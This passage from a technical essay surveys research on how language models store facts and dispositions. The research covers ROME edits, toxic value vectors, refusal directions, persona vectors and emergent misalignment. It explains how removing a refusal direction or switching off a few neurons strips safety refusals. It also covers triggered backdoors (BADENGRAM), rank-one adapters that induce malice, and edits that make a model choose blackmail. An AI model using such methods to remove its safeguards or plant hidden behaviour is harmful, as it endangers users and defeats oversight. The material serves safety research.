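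Li's experiments show that a written row can take over almost completely at its cue. Across 16 facts in a model of 1.2 billion weights, writing a fact raised the gate at the end of the cue from 0.02 to 0.99, while gates elsewhere stayed at about 0.04. Training the rows had also trained the gate to open, and it opened much further than in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, where Chen and colleagues recorded a quarter of full strength for a rare title.

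Li also found no change at other positions. In those tests the answer comes right after the cue, but in a conversation the cue might be in the user's message, before a long reply. Attention in the later blocks can carry the added vector from the cue to the reply, so the cue can still affect the model's behavior there.

How long the effect would last is uncertain. When Li trained rows on only the first token of each answer, the model often got the first word right and then wrote noise. Training on whole answers fixed this. A curt manner has to continue through a whole reply, but the model reads different rows at each new token, so either many rows would have to contain the manner or the backbone would have to continue in the style of the opening words. Depth also matters, since writing the same facts into the earlier of the model's two lookups cut recall from perfect to about a quarter because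 the layers above reworked the change. Habits should therefore be harder to write into Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, whose only table is in the second block, although Gao and colleagues did promote single tokens there.

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) found in *BADENGRAM* that conditional memory can carry a harmful behaviour that appears only when triggered, while the backbone stays unchanged.

### A statement about the assistant

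A memory could also carry a disposition as a stored statement, without a common push or a cue for each act. Suppose the table learns "Iris, the firm's assistant, keeps her answers short" the same way it learned the address. The slots don't directly make short replies more likely. They only let later layers represent a claim about Iris, and the model's replies change if the backbone treats that claim as a description of how it should write. Experiments in which training ordinary models on plain statements changed their behavior suggest that this can happen.

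Such a sentence is the easiest kind for the selection rule to write to memory, because ordinary text probably seldom uses the slots it uses. A test of factual learning would also count storing it as a success.

The hard part is getting from the statement to the conduct. The model has to read the slots in conversations where nobody asks about Iris and draw a conclusion from them. Li tested a similar step by teaching a model pairs of ordinary facts, such as "my doctor is Patel" and "Patel works at Globex", and then asking where the doctor works. The model recalled the single facts 99.2 per cent of the time. It answered correctly 90.6 per cent of the time when the question happened to end in the same words as the second stored fact, but only 12.9 per cent of the time when it had to combine the two facts.

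By the same logic, an assistant might say that Iris keeps her answers short and still write four paragraphs about a recipe, because a request for a recipe contains no words that lead to the rows about Iris. But many operators begin every conversation with hidden instructions. If these include the words "You are Iris", the model reads the rows for that name each time, and attention can then bring whatever those rows add into the reply.

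Whether the model acts on a stored fact depends on the backbone. When Li stored facts about 20 invented users in table rows, the model answered 23 per cent of indirect questions about them, little better than without the rows. Li then added one shared adapter, trained on ten other users to reason from facts given in the prompt. With the same rows, the model now answered 44 per cent, although the adapter contained nothing about the 20 users. The model was small and had not been trained to follow instructions, so a released assistant might need no adapter. Learned queries may also make this easier than hashes, because they select slots by meaning, but Lin and colleagues did not test indirect questions of this kind.

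### The content of a goal and the means of pursuing it

A goal is harder to fit into a table than a manner or a habit, because the actions that serve it vary with the situation. For the telephone company, the table could hold "this assistant wants fewer customers to cancel", but pursuing that goal means working out what each customer might respond to, noticing when a discount is unavailable and trying something else.

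A table could in principle store the best move for every situation in advance, but the number of situations grows too fast. Ten customer features, such as contract type and reason for leaving, with four possible values each give 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, exactly the number of slots in a table built from two lists of 1,024 half-keys. An eleventh feature would need a table four times as large. A real layer mixes many slots per token, so it can handle cases where the features' effects just add up. The number of combinations matters when the right move depends on how the features combine, and those are the cases that call for planning.

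Cheng and colleagues compared memory with experts and concluded that memory cannot replace computation. They argue that a model with too much of its capacity in the table has too little left for dynamic, context-dependent reasoning. Their evidence is the loss on general text, and they did not test planning, but the conclusion fits the arithmetic above.

The backbone of a capable assistant can already take an aim from a user's prompt and work towards it, changing its approach when something fails. A table may therefore need to supply only the aim, in a few slots, much as it supplies a fact such as an address. Even if the backbone is frozen, so that the model's planning ability stays fixed, the table could still change what the model plans for. The same stored sentence could have no effect in a small model that only completes text and serious effects in an assistant that can send emails and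 change accounts.

An aim stored in a table is still less available to the model than one in the prompt. Attention can return to the prompt at any point in the reply, whereas the table contributes only where the model reads the relevant slots. A model that reasons in writing can partly make up for this, as it did with the facts that Cai and colleagues edited. It could retrieve the aim each time it writes the words that lead to it, for instance while it considers how to answer a customer who wants to leave.

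## Where behaviour is held in ordinary feed-forward layers

Ordinary feed-forward layers also work as key-value memories. Researchers have studied their values for years and found grammar and insults in them as well as facts. They have also found that some behaviour depends on attention, or on small changes to thousands of neurons at once.

### Tracing facts to the middle layers

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, wanted to know where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, keeps facts such as the Space Needle's being in Seattle. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the first run the model answers "Seattle", and the program records every intermediate vector. In the second, the program adds random noise to the vectors for the building's name, so the model usually gets the answer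 wrong. The third run repeats the noisy one but puts back a single recorded vector, at one token and one layer. The gain in the probability of the right answer is that vector's indirect effect:

IE = P(Seattle | noise, one vector restored) − P(Seattle | noise).

Averaged over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream after layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only what one feed-forward layer had added at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, and doing the same for an attention layer recovered up to 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt, just before the answer. Meng and colleagues infer that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model retrieve stored information about a subject when the model processes the end of its name, and that attention later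 copies this information to the position where the model predicts the answer. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) includes a reproduction on a newer model, Gemma-2-2B, in which feed-forward layers 3 to 10 had the clearest advantage over attention.

To test their account, Meng and colleagues wrote new facts into one middle layer with a method they call ROME. In the formula FFN(x) = W₂ · σ(W₁x), let h stand for the long inner vector σ(W₁x). ROME treats W₂ as a store that turns each h into an output. It takes k\*, the average h at the end of the subject's name over 50 short random contexts. It then searches for v\*, an output that would make the model answer "Paris" without otherwise changing what it takes the Space Needle to be. Finally it replaces W₂ with

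W₂ + (v\* − W₂k\*) (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*),

where the matrix C records how strongly ordinary text uses each part of h. At the subject's name the layer now outputs exactly v\*. For any other inner vector k, the output changes by the same vector v\* − W₂k\*, scaled by

(k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*).

Suppose h has two entries, and ordinary text uses the first heavily and the second rarely, so C has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If k\* is (1, 1), a token with k = (1, 0) receives 0.01/1.01 of the change, about 1 per cent. Without C it would receive half. In ROME, C therefore keeps the change away from whatever all text uses, roughly as the logarithm in TF-IDF does in sparse memory finetuning.

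ROME edits a model by adding a matrix that is a single column times a single row, which amounts to one new value with one new key. On a standard set of factual questions, the edited model gave the requested new answer 99.8 per cent of the time, compared with 22.2 per cent before the edit.

### Edits that work in the wrong layer

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether editing a fact works best in the layers where it is stored. They used GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and 6 billion weights. For each of 652 facts that the model knew, they traced how much each layer's feed-forward output restored the answer, then used ROME to overwrite the fact at various layers. Tracing placed many facts outside layers 4 to 9, the layers usually chosen for editing, with some in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20.

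The edits achieved 99 per cent of the possible gain in the new answer's probability at layer 6, and over 96 per cent at every other layer tested except the last. Edits at layer 6 were slightly less successful for facts that had been traced to that layer (a correlation of −0.13). The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8 per cent. Much of that variation presumably comes from the failures at the last layer, so the tracing result could add little. But it also added at most 3.2 percentage points when Hase and colleagues tried other kinds of edit, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it.

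They suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Each layer adds to the residual stream, so a large enough addition from one layer can outweigh what several others contribute.

This weakens one argument for a frozen backbone. Even if an assistant's behaviour comes entirely from weights outside the memory table, a vector from the table could override it, much as an edit at layer 6 overrides a fact traced to layer 18. The experiments covered only short factual prompts in fairly small models, so extending the result from facts to behaviour is an inference.

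### Grammar in the same neurons

A neuron in a feed-forward layer is one key together with its value. Dai and colleagues (2022) claimed that a fact such as Canada's capital is stored in two to five "knowledge neurons", and that suppressing them makes the model less likely to give the fact. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same search to grammar. Using sentence pairs such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses", they looked for the neurons that contribute most to the correct word. In BERT, a model that fills in missing words, one neuron in layer 10 responded to both "this" and "that", and one in layer 9 responded to both "these" and "those".

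Putting "those" before a plural noun is a tendency that holds over a very wide range of sentences, not a triple of subject, relation and object. It therefore fits the definition of a disposition, though it is closer to a skill than to a personality trait. The neurons that carry it are keys and values of the same kind as the ones that carry facts.

Niu and colleagues also doubt that the edited facts count as knowledge. If an editor changes Canada's capital to Rome, the model should agree that Rome is the capital of Canada. If it learns that a dentist treats toothache, it should accept that a dentist treats tooth pain. Edits made with the ROME method did badly on both tests. Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns", which people can often interpret but which don't correspond to facts or rules of grammar.

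That is a reason to think such a store could hold ways of speaking, since a fixed opening or a favourite insult is a pattern of expression. The effects were modest, though. Suppressing the neurons changed the probabilities of words but seldom changed which word was most probable.

Facts aren't confined to feed-forward layers either. Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, traced how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The capital of France is". Two attention heads, in layers 9 and 10, bring "France" to the end of the sentence, and a later feed-forward layer pushes the residual stream towards "Paris". The head in layer 9 can also turn some countries into their capitals by itself. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, prove that either the attention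 weights or the feed-forward weights of a one-layer transformer can hold all the facts, if there are enough weights. They also show that a simplified version of the model goes through a stage in training when its answers depend only on the relation, not the subject. The modules that Gao and colleagues attached to GPT-2 showed the same error when they gave unknown towns the founding years of known ones.

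Lv and colleagues also describe a tendency that is not tied to any particular fact. In every model they studied, the last layer lowers the probability of the correct answer. Its attention heads add frequent words to the residual stream, and its feed-forward layer pushes the stream towards an average word. This probably protects the model from large losses when it is confidently wrong.

### Value vectors for insults

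Toxic language is a better test of manner, because a model can be abusive about any subject. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for its source in GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers with 4,096 neurons each. They first trained a simple classifier, or probe, to tell toxic from harmless comments using the residual stream in the last layer, with 94 per cent accuracy. The probe is a vector, and the residual stream of toxic text tends to point in the same direction.

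They then searched the model's 98,304 value vectors for those closest in direction to the probe. They multiplied each of these by the model's word vectors to score how strongly it promotes each word. One value in layer 12 promotes "delusional", "hypocritical", "arrogant" and "nonsense", and one in layer 18 promotes "whining", "idiots", "stupid" and "smug". Others promote obscenities. Nobody had trained the model to be rude, so it must have learned these values from ordinary web text, along with its facts.

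Subtracting one of these value vectors from the last layer's residual stream reduced toxicity on 1,199 provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.305, on a scale where 1 is certainly toxic. Subtracting the probe reduced it to 0.245. Both subtractions made the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, with perplexity rising from 21.7 to about 23.5.

The values of a memory table are trained on the same kind of text as feed-forward layers during pretraining, so some slots probably promote contempt or flattery too. A tester could look for them by multiplying each slot's value by the output matrix W_o and then by the word vectors. The result would be approximate because of the gate.

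### What preference training changes

Lee and colleagues then trained the rudeness out of GPT-2 medium with direct preference optimisation (DPO). For each prompt x, the trainer supplies a preferred continuation y₊ and a rejected one y₋, and training minimises

−log sigmoid( β [r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋)] ), with r(x, y) = log( P_new(y | x) / P_old(y | x) ).

The loss falls when the preferred text gains more probability than the rejected text, relative to the old model. β controls how strongly training keeps the new model close to the old one. Lee and colleagues prepared 24,576 pairs in which the rejected text was toxic, and training converged after about 6,000 of them. Toxicity fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

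The insulting value vectors were still there after training. Each part of the model, including the toxic keys and values, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its state before training. But the model activated the toxic values less strongly, because many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to a shift in the residual stream away from the toxic keys.

Most of these changes went through neurons that were almost inactive. GPT-2's nonlinear function gives such a neuron a small negative activation instead of zero, so changing its value vector still has a slight effect. Suppose 1,000 inactive neurons each have an activation of −0.05, and training moves each value vector by −0.002 along the same direction. The layer's output then moves by 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.002 = 0.1 along that direction, though each neuron has barely changed.

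To test this account, Lee and colleagues made seven of the toxic keys ten times as long, so that the shifted residual stream activated them again. Toxicity returned to 0.458, and the model predicted ordinary text as well as before.

This model behaved well by avoiding an ability that remained in its weights. A memory update could disrupt that avoidance without storing any insults. The toxic values that Lee and colleagues list are in layers 12 to 19 of 24, so an update to an earlier memory layer could happen to push the residual stream back towards their keys and make the frozen backbone produce insults again.

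Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested how much of the drop in toxicity after DPO comes from reduced activation of toxic neurons. They repeated the training on GPT-2 medium and three larger models. They then set the 256 most toxic neurons in each original model to their post-training activations and left everything else unchanged.

| Toxicity score | GPT-2 medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
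|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| After DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| Original model with 256 toxic neurons changed | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Original model with all four groups changed | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |

The toxic neurons accounted for 24 per cent of the reduction in GPT-2 medium, 16.5 per cent in Mistral-7B, 3.1 per cent in Llama and 2.5 per cent in Gemma. Yang and colleagues say these neurons make up less than 0.05 per cent of all feed-forward neurons, but 256 neurons are 0.26 per cent of those in GPT-2 medium. The 0.05 per cent figure fits only a stricter selection of neurons whose values clearly promote toxic words. There were 3 to 14 of these in the larger models, and they explained at most 2 per cent of the reduction.

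The rest of the reduction came from neurons all over the model. A neuron contributes its activation times its value vector, so its contribution to toxicity falls if a value vector that points towards toxicity gets a lower activation, or if one that points away from it gets a higher activation. In both cases the activation can be positive or slightly negative, which gives the four groups in the table. These groups contain a little over half of all the neurons, and the remaining neurons moved slightly in the toxic direction.

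Yang and colleagues then imitated the training without changing any weights. They changed the activations of 55 per cent of the neurons by 1 per cent each, in whichever direction made the output less toxic. In all four models, toxicity fell at least as far as it had with DPO, although Llama's continuations of Wikipedia sentences overlapped noticeably less with the originals.

A memory layer can't spread a behaviour across thousands of small changes, because it reads only a few slots for each token. But those changes had their effect by adding up to a fairly uniform shift of the residual stream. Lee and colleagues showed, by subtracting the probe, that one vector can supply much of such a shift.

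### A direction for refusal

Researchers have found such a vector for refusals. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, took the average residual stream on harmful instructions and subtracted the average on harmless ones. Call the difference r, and r̂ the same vector scaled to length 1. They removed it from the residual stream x at every layer and every token by computing

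x − r̂ (r̂ · x),

which leaves the rest of x as it was. The chat models they tested normally refuse nearly all of the 100 harmful requests in a standard test, and after this change they complied with many more. When Arditi and colleagues instead added r to the residual stream, the models refused harmless instructions.

Later work complicates the idea of a single direction. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated a direction for recognising harm, which they read at the end of the user's instruction, from a direction for refusing, which they read just after it. Some prompts that trick a model into complying remove the refusal but not the recognition. Guo and colleagues saw a similar pattern after harmless fine-tuning, when the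 internal signs of a harmful request survived but the refusals did not.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including those made for safety, because the model lacks an ability, or because a request is unclear. Each kind had its own direction, and the safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled the others. Yet adding any of these directions had much the same effect, with the model refusing more harmless requests as it refused more harmful ones. The paper proposes that all refusals share a core of features, and that the features specific to each kind mainly affect how the model phrases the refusal.

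A slot whose value contained r would therefore make the model more likely to refuse whenever it read the slot, and a slot containing −r would make it more likely to comply. The second case is more worrying for updates about dangerous subjects, because training on text that explains a hazardous procedure without hesitation pushes the slots for that subject to make compliance more likely as well as to store the facts.

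### Which components refuse

The refusal direction is in the residual stream, which every layer adds to, so its existence doesn't show which layers write it. In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) attached an on/off switch to each attention head and feed-forward neuron of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then trained the switches on 100 examples to find a small set of heads and neurons that the refusals depend on. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded with different sets switched off.

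| Components switched off | Requests like those in training | Harmful tasks for agents | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 7.9% | 69.7% |
| 3.03% of heads and 0.79% of neurons | 96.9% | 81.5% | 64.2% |
| 8.89% of heads | 60.2% | 60.0% | 59.3% |
| 0.32% of neurons | 96.1% | 96.6% | 64.2% |

Feed-forward neurons seem to matter more than attention heads for refusal. Switching off one neuron in 300 removed nearly all refusals, while switching off one head in 11 removed fewer and did more damage to general knowledge. This doesn't show that those neurons store the refusal behaviour, because switching them off would also stop refusals if they only recognised danger or passed on a signal from elsewhere.

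Yu and colleagues also switched off everything except the selected heads and neurons, and no harmful request succeeded. They take this as proof that the small set is sufficient for refusing. The evidence is weak, because a model without 99 per cent of its heads could hardly write usable instructions for anything.

Their test of further training is more useful. When they trained the model to be more helpful without updating the selected components, the share of harmless replies on one safety test fell only from 95 to about 94 per cent. When they used LoRA instead, it fell to 89.3 per cent. So protecting the components behind a disposition can preserve it, at least when the training doesn't work against it.

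They also trained the same model to refuse any request that began with three invented words, then looked for the components involved, this time splitting the attention layers into neurons as well. Switching off 0.42 per cent of all neurons cut these refusals from 100 per cent to zero on requests like those in training and to 0.4 per cent on others. The model's MMLU score fell by less than two points.

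This habit occupied a very small part of the model, whereas the reduction in toxicity involved more than half the neurons. The difference may be due as much to the training method as to the kind of disposition. DPO penalises any departure from the original model, and Lee and colleagues think this penalty favours many tiny changes. The training that planted the habit had no such penalty.

### Directions for personality

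*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) extended the search for directions to character traits, including malice, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Another model turns a plain-language description of the trait into instructions that call for it and instructions that call for its opposite. The assistant answers the same questions under both sets of instructions, and the persona vector is the difference between the average residual-stream activations over the two sets of answers. Adding the vector to the residual stream while the assistant writes strengthens the trait.

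The vectors also help explain how fine-tuning changes personality. After training chat models on a variety of texts, the researchers measured how far the residual stream had moved along each persona vector. This shift closely tracked how strongly the model then showed the trait, whether or not the trainers had intended the change. Many different weight updates thus affect character in the same way, by moving the residual stream along one line.

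A persona vector describes the sum of what attention and feed-forward layers have added, so it doesn't show how much each supplied. For a memory table, it matters more whether one feed-forward layer can supply enough by itself.

### One key and one value

Experiments on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad example, such as harmful medical advice, begins to behave badly on unrelated subjects, indicate that ordinary feed-forward layers can store dispositions. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the smallest change that still produces the effect. They trained a rank-one LoRA on the matrix W₂ of a single feed-forward layer in the middle of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and froze all the other weights. After training on bad advice, the model sometimes gave malicious answers to open-ended questions unrelated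 to the advice, although most of its answers stayed normal.

A rank-one LoRA replaces W₂ with W₂ + b aᵀ, where a and b are single vectors. With h again standing for the layer's inner vector, the output becomes

W₂h + (a · h) b.

The product a · h is the key's score, and the layer adds the value b in proportion to it. The adapter is thus one extra key and one extra value. ROME's edit has the same form, with C⁻¹k\* as the key, and it changes where the model places the Space Needle. Whether a rank-one update carries a fact or a disposition therefore depends on which tokens the key responds to and what the value promotes, not on the update's mathematical form. ROME computes its key so that it responds to one name and hardly to anything else. Turner and colleagues learned their key through training, and nothing in that training kept the key from responding to ordinary conversation.

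A memory slot also has one key and one value, but the layer uses it differently.

| | ROME edit | Trained rank-one adapter | Slot in the layer of Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the key arises | computed from one subject's name | trained along with the value | frozen, while training changes the value |
| Where it contributes | mainly at that name | at every token, in proportion to the score | only where a head ranks it among its best 32 |
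| Sign of the weight | positive or negative | positive or negative | always positive |
| Gate on the value | none | none | one factor per entry, from the context |

If an adapter scores 2, 0.5 and −0.3 at three successive tokens, it adds 2b, 0.5b and −0.3b. A slot with the same key might be among the best matches only at the first token, in which case it would contribute nothing at the other two.

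Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, used nine rank-one adapters, each on the feed-forward layer of a different block. Each adapter has a single score per token, so the researchers could see when it was active and what it did. Six of the nine contributed to general misbehaviour, and two mainly to bad advice on the subject of the training data. One short training run therefore produced both broad and narrow tendencies, in separate key-value pairs.

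They also extracted a direction for misalignment from one misaligned model and removed it from others trained on different data or with larger adapters. The bad behaviour largely disappeared from these too. This suggests that the original assistant already had something like this direction, perhaps from the many unpleasant characters in its pretraining text, and that the adapters only had to push towards it. If so, a memory table wouldn't need to contain a bad character to bring one out.

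The small size of a memory update would not prevent it from changing a disposition. A rank-one adapter on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct trains 18,944 numbers, one for each of the 13,824 entries in the inner vector h and the 5,120 in the residual stream. Sparse memory finetuning changes up to 500 slots of 1,024 numbers each to teach a single fact, about 27 times as many. The frozen keys are a more serious obstacle. The adapter could learn a key that responded across many subjects, whereas a memory update would have to write a broad trait into slots that existing queries select and the TF-IDF rule allows, such as those the model reads mainly in chat.

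## Changing personality and conduct by editing feed-forward weights

Researchers built model editors such as ROME to correct single facts, but a ROME edit has the same form as the adapter Turner and colleagues used to make a chat model misbehave on unrelated subjects, so an editor might be able to write a disposition without a long training run. Several groups have tried this with persona traits and moral choices. Their results are a useful guide for memory tables, which also add new material by changing a few values at a time.

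Locate-then-edit methods such as ROME use a feed-forward layer's inner vector at the subject's name as the key, and compute a new value that makes the model give the chosen answer. The editor supplies a subject, a prompt and a target word, which together do not have to express a fact.

### Opinions in character

Mao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Personality For Large Language Models*, tried to edit a trait in much the same way as a fact. Each edit joins a topic to a trait, such as the band Coldplay to neuroticism, a proneness to worry, low spirits and anger. After this edit, the model should answer a question about Coldplay by saying that the hype around the band sometimes overwhelms it a little, and its opinions on all other topics should stay the same. The trigger is as narrow as it is for a fact, but the output is a few sentences that express the trait instead of a name.

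The researchers chose neuroticism, extraversion and agreeableness from the Big Five, the five broad traits psychologists use to describe personality. They used OpenAI's GPT-4 to generate 18,000 opinions on 2,000 topics, expressing these three traits. People checked the opinions on 200 topics, and the researchers trained a classifier on the checked texts, then used it to filter the rest and later to evaluate the edited models.

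The comparison covers four methods. MEND trains a helper network that converts the fine-tuning gradient for one example into a change to the model's weights. SERAC leaves the weights alone and handles edited topics with a small separate model. IKE puts worked examples in the prompt, and the fourth method gives the model a plain instruction. None of the four is a locate-then-edit method, and only MEND stores anything in the model's own weights. The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B-chat.

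| Method | Match with the prepared opinion | Disturbance of other topics | Own replies in the wanted character |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 48.6 | 0.8 | 29.8% |
| SERAC | 51.7 | 0.2 | no fluent text |
| Instruction | 35.3 | 23.8 | 68.5% |
| IKE | 45.8 | 14.1 | 72.0% |

The first two columns are based on the probabilities that the edited model gives to prepared texts, and MEND and SERAC look best on these. The last column is based on what the model writes itself. A random guess among the three characters would be right about a third of the time, so MEND did no better than chance, even after Mao and colleagues had removed its incoherent replies. MEND reached 35.5 per cent with GPT-J, an older model that isn't trained for chat.

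Mao and colleagues call the task difficult because methods that train on the new opinions tend to damage the model's prose, while methods that preserve it rely on the prompt. They also conclude that a score based on the probability of prepared text poorly predicts what a model will write. For a fact, the score and the model's output agree closely because the answer is only a word or two.

SERAC's result is only weak evidence against memory tables. SERAC protected other topics best but couldn't produce complete sentences. However, it generates the reply with a small model, whereas a memory layer adds vectors to a backbone that still generates most of the text.

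A later test makes MEND's results look even worse. Ju, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Probing then Editing Response Personality of Large Language Models*, used the same benchmark, but the prompt asked for one personality trait and the edit aimed at another. On Llama 2 7B Chat, MEND succeeded in 97 and 94 per cent of cases when the target was extraversion, and in none when it was neuroticism or agreeableness. The classifier was apparently labelling almost every reply as extravert, so a test of extraversion alone would have made the edits look successful. GPT-4's ratings of the target trait barely changed or fell. The edits also damaged the model, lowering its MMLU score from 46.5 to about 40 per cent.

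### Treating "I" as the subject of a fact

ROME's method has done better than MEND at changing personality. *Personality Editing for Language Models through Adjusting Self-Referential Queries* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used r-ROME, a more stable version of ROME, to change how a model describes itself. The edits were built from questions in a test based on the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, which sorts people along four either-or dimensions. For a question about whether emotionally resonating things or factual arguments are more persuasive, the prompt ends with "I usually feel more persuaded by", the subject is "I", and the target is "factual". This edit has the same form as one that changes a model's answer about the capital of France.

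They made 12 such edits for each of the eight tendencies in the test, such as Thinking (deciding by logic) and Feeling (deciding by empathy and personal values). They then gave the model messages from a collection of emotional dialogues, instead of repeating the questionnaire, and asked for replies of 100 to 120 words. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, estimated how strongly each reply showed each tendency, using percentages that added up to 100 for each pair, such as Thinking and Feeling.

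The averages below follow from their scores for the eight tendencies.

| Share of the wanted tendency (%) | Qwen-2.5-1.5B, average | Qwen, Thinking | Mistral-7B, average | Mistral, Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50 | 37 | 50 | 38 |
| 12 edits | 61 | 62 | 55 | 44 |
| Fine-tuning on 10,000 to 23,000 examples | 65 | 61 | 56 | 44 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 60 | 31 | 72 | 59 |
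| 12 edits and an instruction | 71 | 67 | 75 | 59 |

Twelve edits had about three quarters of the effect of fine-tuning in the small model and nearly all of it in the larger one. In the larger model, however, editing and fine-tuning each had an effect of only about five points, compared with 22 for a plain instruction. The strongest result was for Thinking in the small model, where the edits raised the score by 25 points, while an instruction to reason coolly made the replies warmer.

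The edits also changed Big Five traits. When Hwang and colleagues edited the models to be less agreeable, the agreeableness score fell from 83 to 65 per cent in Qwen and from 85 to 65 per cent in Mistral. The drop in Mistral was larger than the change any of the eight Myers-Briggs edits produced in that model.

A questionnaire may measure how a model describes itself rather than how it behaves. The dialogue tests partly address this, since the edited sentences were about the model but the test replies were about somebody else's day. Hwang and colleagues also put the same 12 questions and answers into the prompt as examples. This raised the small model's average only from 50 to 52, so the edits did more than show the model some answers. Four human annotators each judged 50 pairs of replies and found the wanted tendency more often in the edited model's replies for every tendency except Perceiving,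 a preference for keeping plans open.

The example replies are less impressive than the scores. A user writes that work went well and that they plan to watch television in the evening. The model edited towards Thinking replies that the user has an interesting perspective, which doesn't fit the message. The model edited towards Feeling begins with "Feeling great!", as if describing its own mood. Hwang and colleagues take these replies as signs of curiosity and empathy, but a judge might be reacting to a few words that the edits made more prominent.

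They also tested whether the edits last when the prompt asks for the opposite tendency, with the measure

R = 1 / |p − 0.5|,

where p is the share of the tendency in the replies. They count a high R as robust. But suppose an edit makes a model lean towards Thinking, and the prompt then asks for warmth. If the replies are still 90 per cent Thinking, R is 2.5. If they drop to 60 per cent, R is 10. The measure rewards a model for being neutral under pressure, so it can't show how firmly the edit holds.

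### How an edit at one word can spread

The ROME formula suggests why an edit at the word "I" can affect a reply that may not contain the word. This explanation is derived here from the formula, and Hwang and colleagues did not measure it. An edit changes the layer's output fully at its own key and partly at any other key, in proportion to how much the two keys overlap. The 12 keys differ because "I" follows a different question in each prompt, but they probably overlap a good deal with one another and with the keys of ordinary replies.

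Suppose that any two of these keys overlap by the same fraction c, and that each edit needs the same push towards the trait in addition to its own target word. The first edit gives a new context a fraction c of the push. The second edit finds that its own key has already received c of the push, so it supplies only the missing 1 − c, and a fraction c of that reaches the new context too. After n edits, the new context has received

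1 − (1 − c)ⁿ

of the full push. If c is 0.1, this is 10 per cent after one edit, 34 per cent after four and 72 per cent after 12. Each edit alone is nearly local, but the edits agree about the trait, so the shared part builds up.

The measurements roughly fit the formula. The small model's Thinking score was 37 per cent before editing, 52 after four edits, 59 after eight and 62 after 12. It then fell to 60 after 16, which the formula doesn't predict. Hwang and colleagues think that extra edits add redundancy or instability.

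The choice of "I" as the subject also matters. ROME edits normally use a name because its key occurs in few texts, whereas an assistant uses "I" constantly. ROME can therefore make a narrow or a broad edit, depending on the subject. Spreading the edits over several layers with MEMIT, a successor to ROME for editing many facts at once, worked less well, raising Thinking only to 45 per cent.

### One scenario and conduct elsewhere

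In *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025) extended editing from personality to moral choices. They treat a choice as a triple whose subject is a situation and whose object is what the model would do in it. In one example, they ask a model how it would act as a security guard who witnesses shoplifting. Before editing, its answer is to apprehend the shoplifter and contact the authorities. After a malicious edit, its answer is to blackmail the shoplifter in return for silence. Other edits have an action as the subject and a moral verdict as the object.

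Their benchmark, BehaviorBench, has 1,001 scenarios from ten sets. The model has to choose an action in 201 of them and judge one in the other 800. Some are easy, such as whether to give teammates credit for a group project. Others are dilemmas, such as a family's request that a doctor end the life of a dying patient who can no longer speak.

The main comparison tested three editing methods on five open models with 7 or 8 billion weights, among them Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen3. The methods were ROME, FT-M, which fine-tunes selected layers, and in-context editing, which puts the new answer into the prompt. Huang and colleagues report that ROME and FT-M were highly effective at changing the answer to a single scenario, in both the benevolent and the malicious direction, and more consistent than in-context editing. They could test 20 proprietary models only with in-context editing, since they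 had no access to the weights. Newer models, such as Claude 3.7 and o3, resisted malicious instructions better than older ones, but this result concerns obedience to a prompt and is little evidence about what the weights store.

Then they made one edit and tested the model's moral accuracy on other scenarios, measured as the share of answers that match the benchmark's labels. They report substantial shifts across models and across easy and hard scenarios, again mostly larger with ROME and FT-M than with in-context editing. Editing an action and editing a verdict had about the same effect. Among the areas of ethics they compared, edits took hold most readily for justice and virtue and least readily for duties.

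If these shifts are what they seem to be, a single update to feed-forward weights changed conduct across a wide range of situations, which fits the definition of a disposition. The evidence falls short of showing this because the model only answered questions about what it would do. An assistant could say it would blackmail a shoplifter and still behave properly with real customers and accounts, or the reverse. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested only in text and not in more complex settings. Hwang and colleagues come closer to measuring conduct because they scored the replies that a user would receive.

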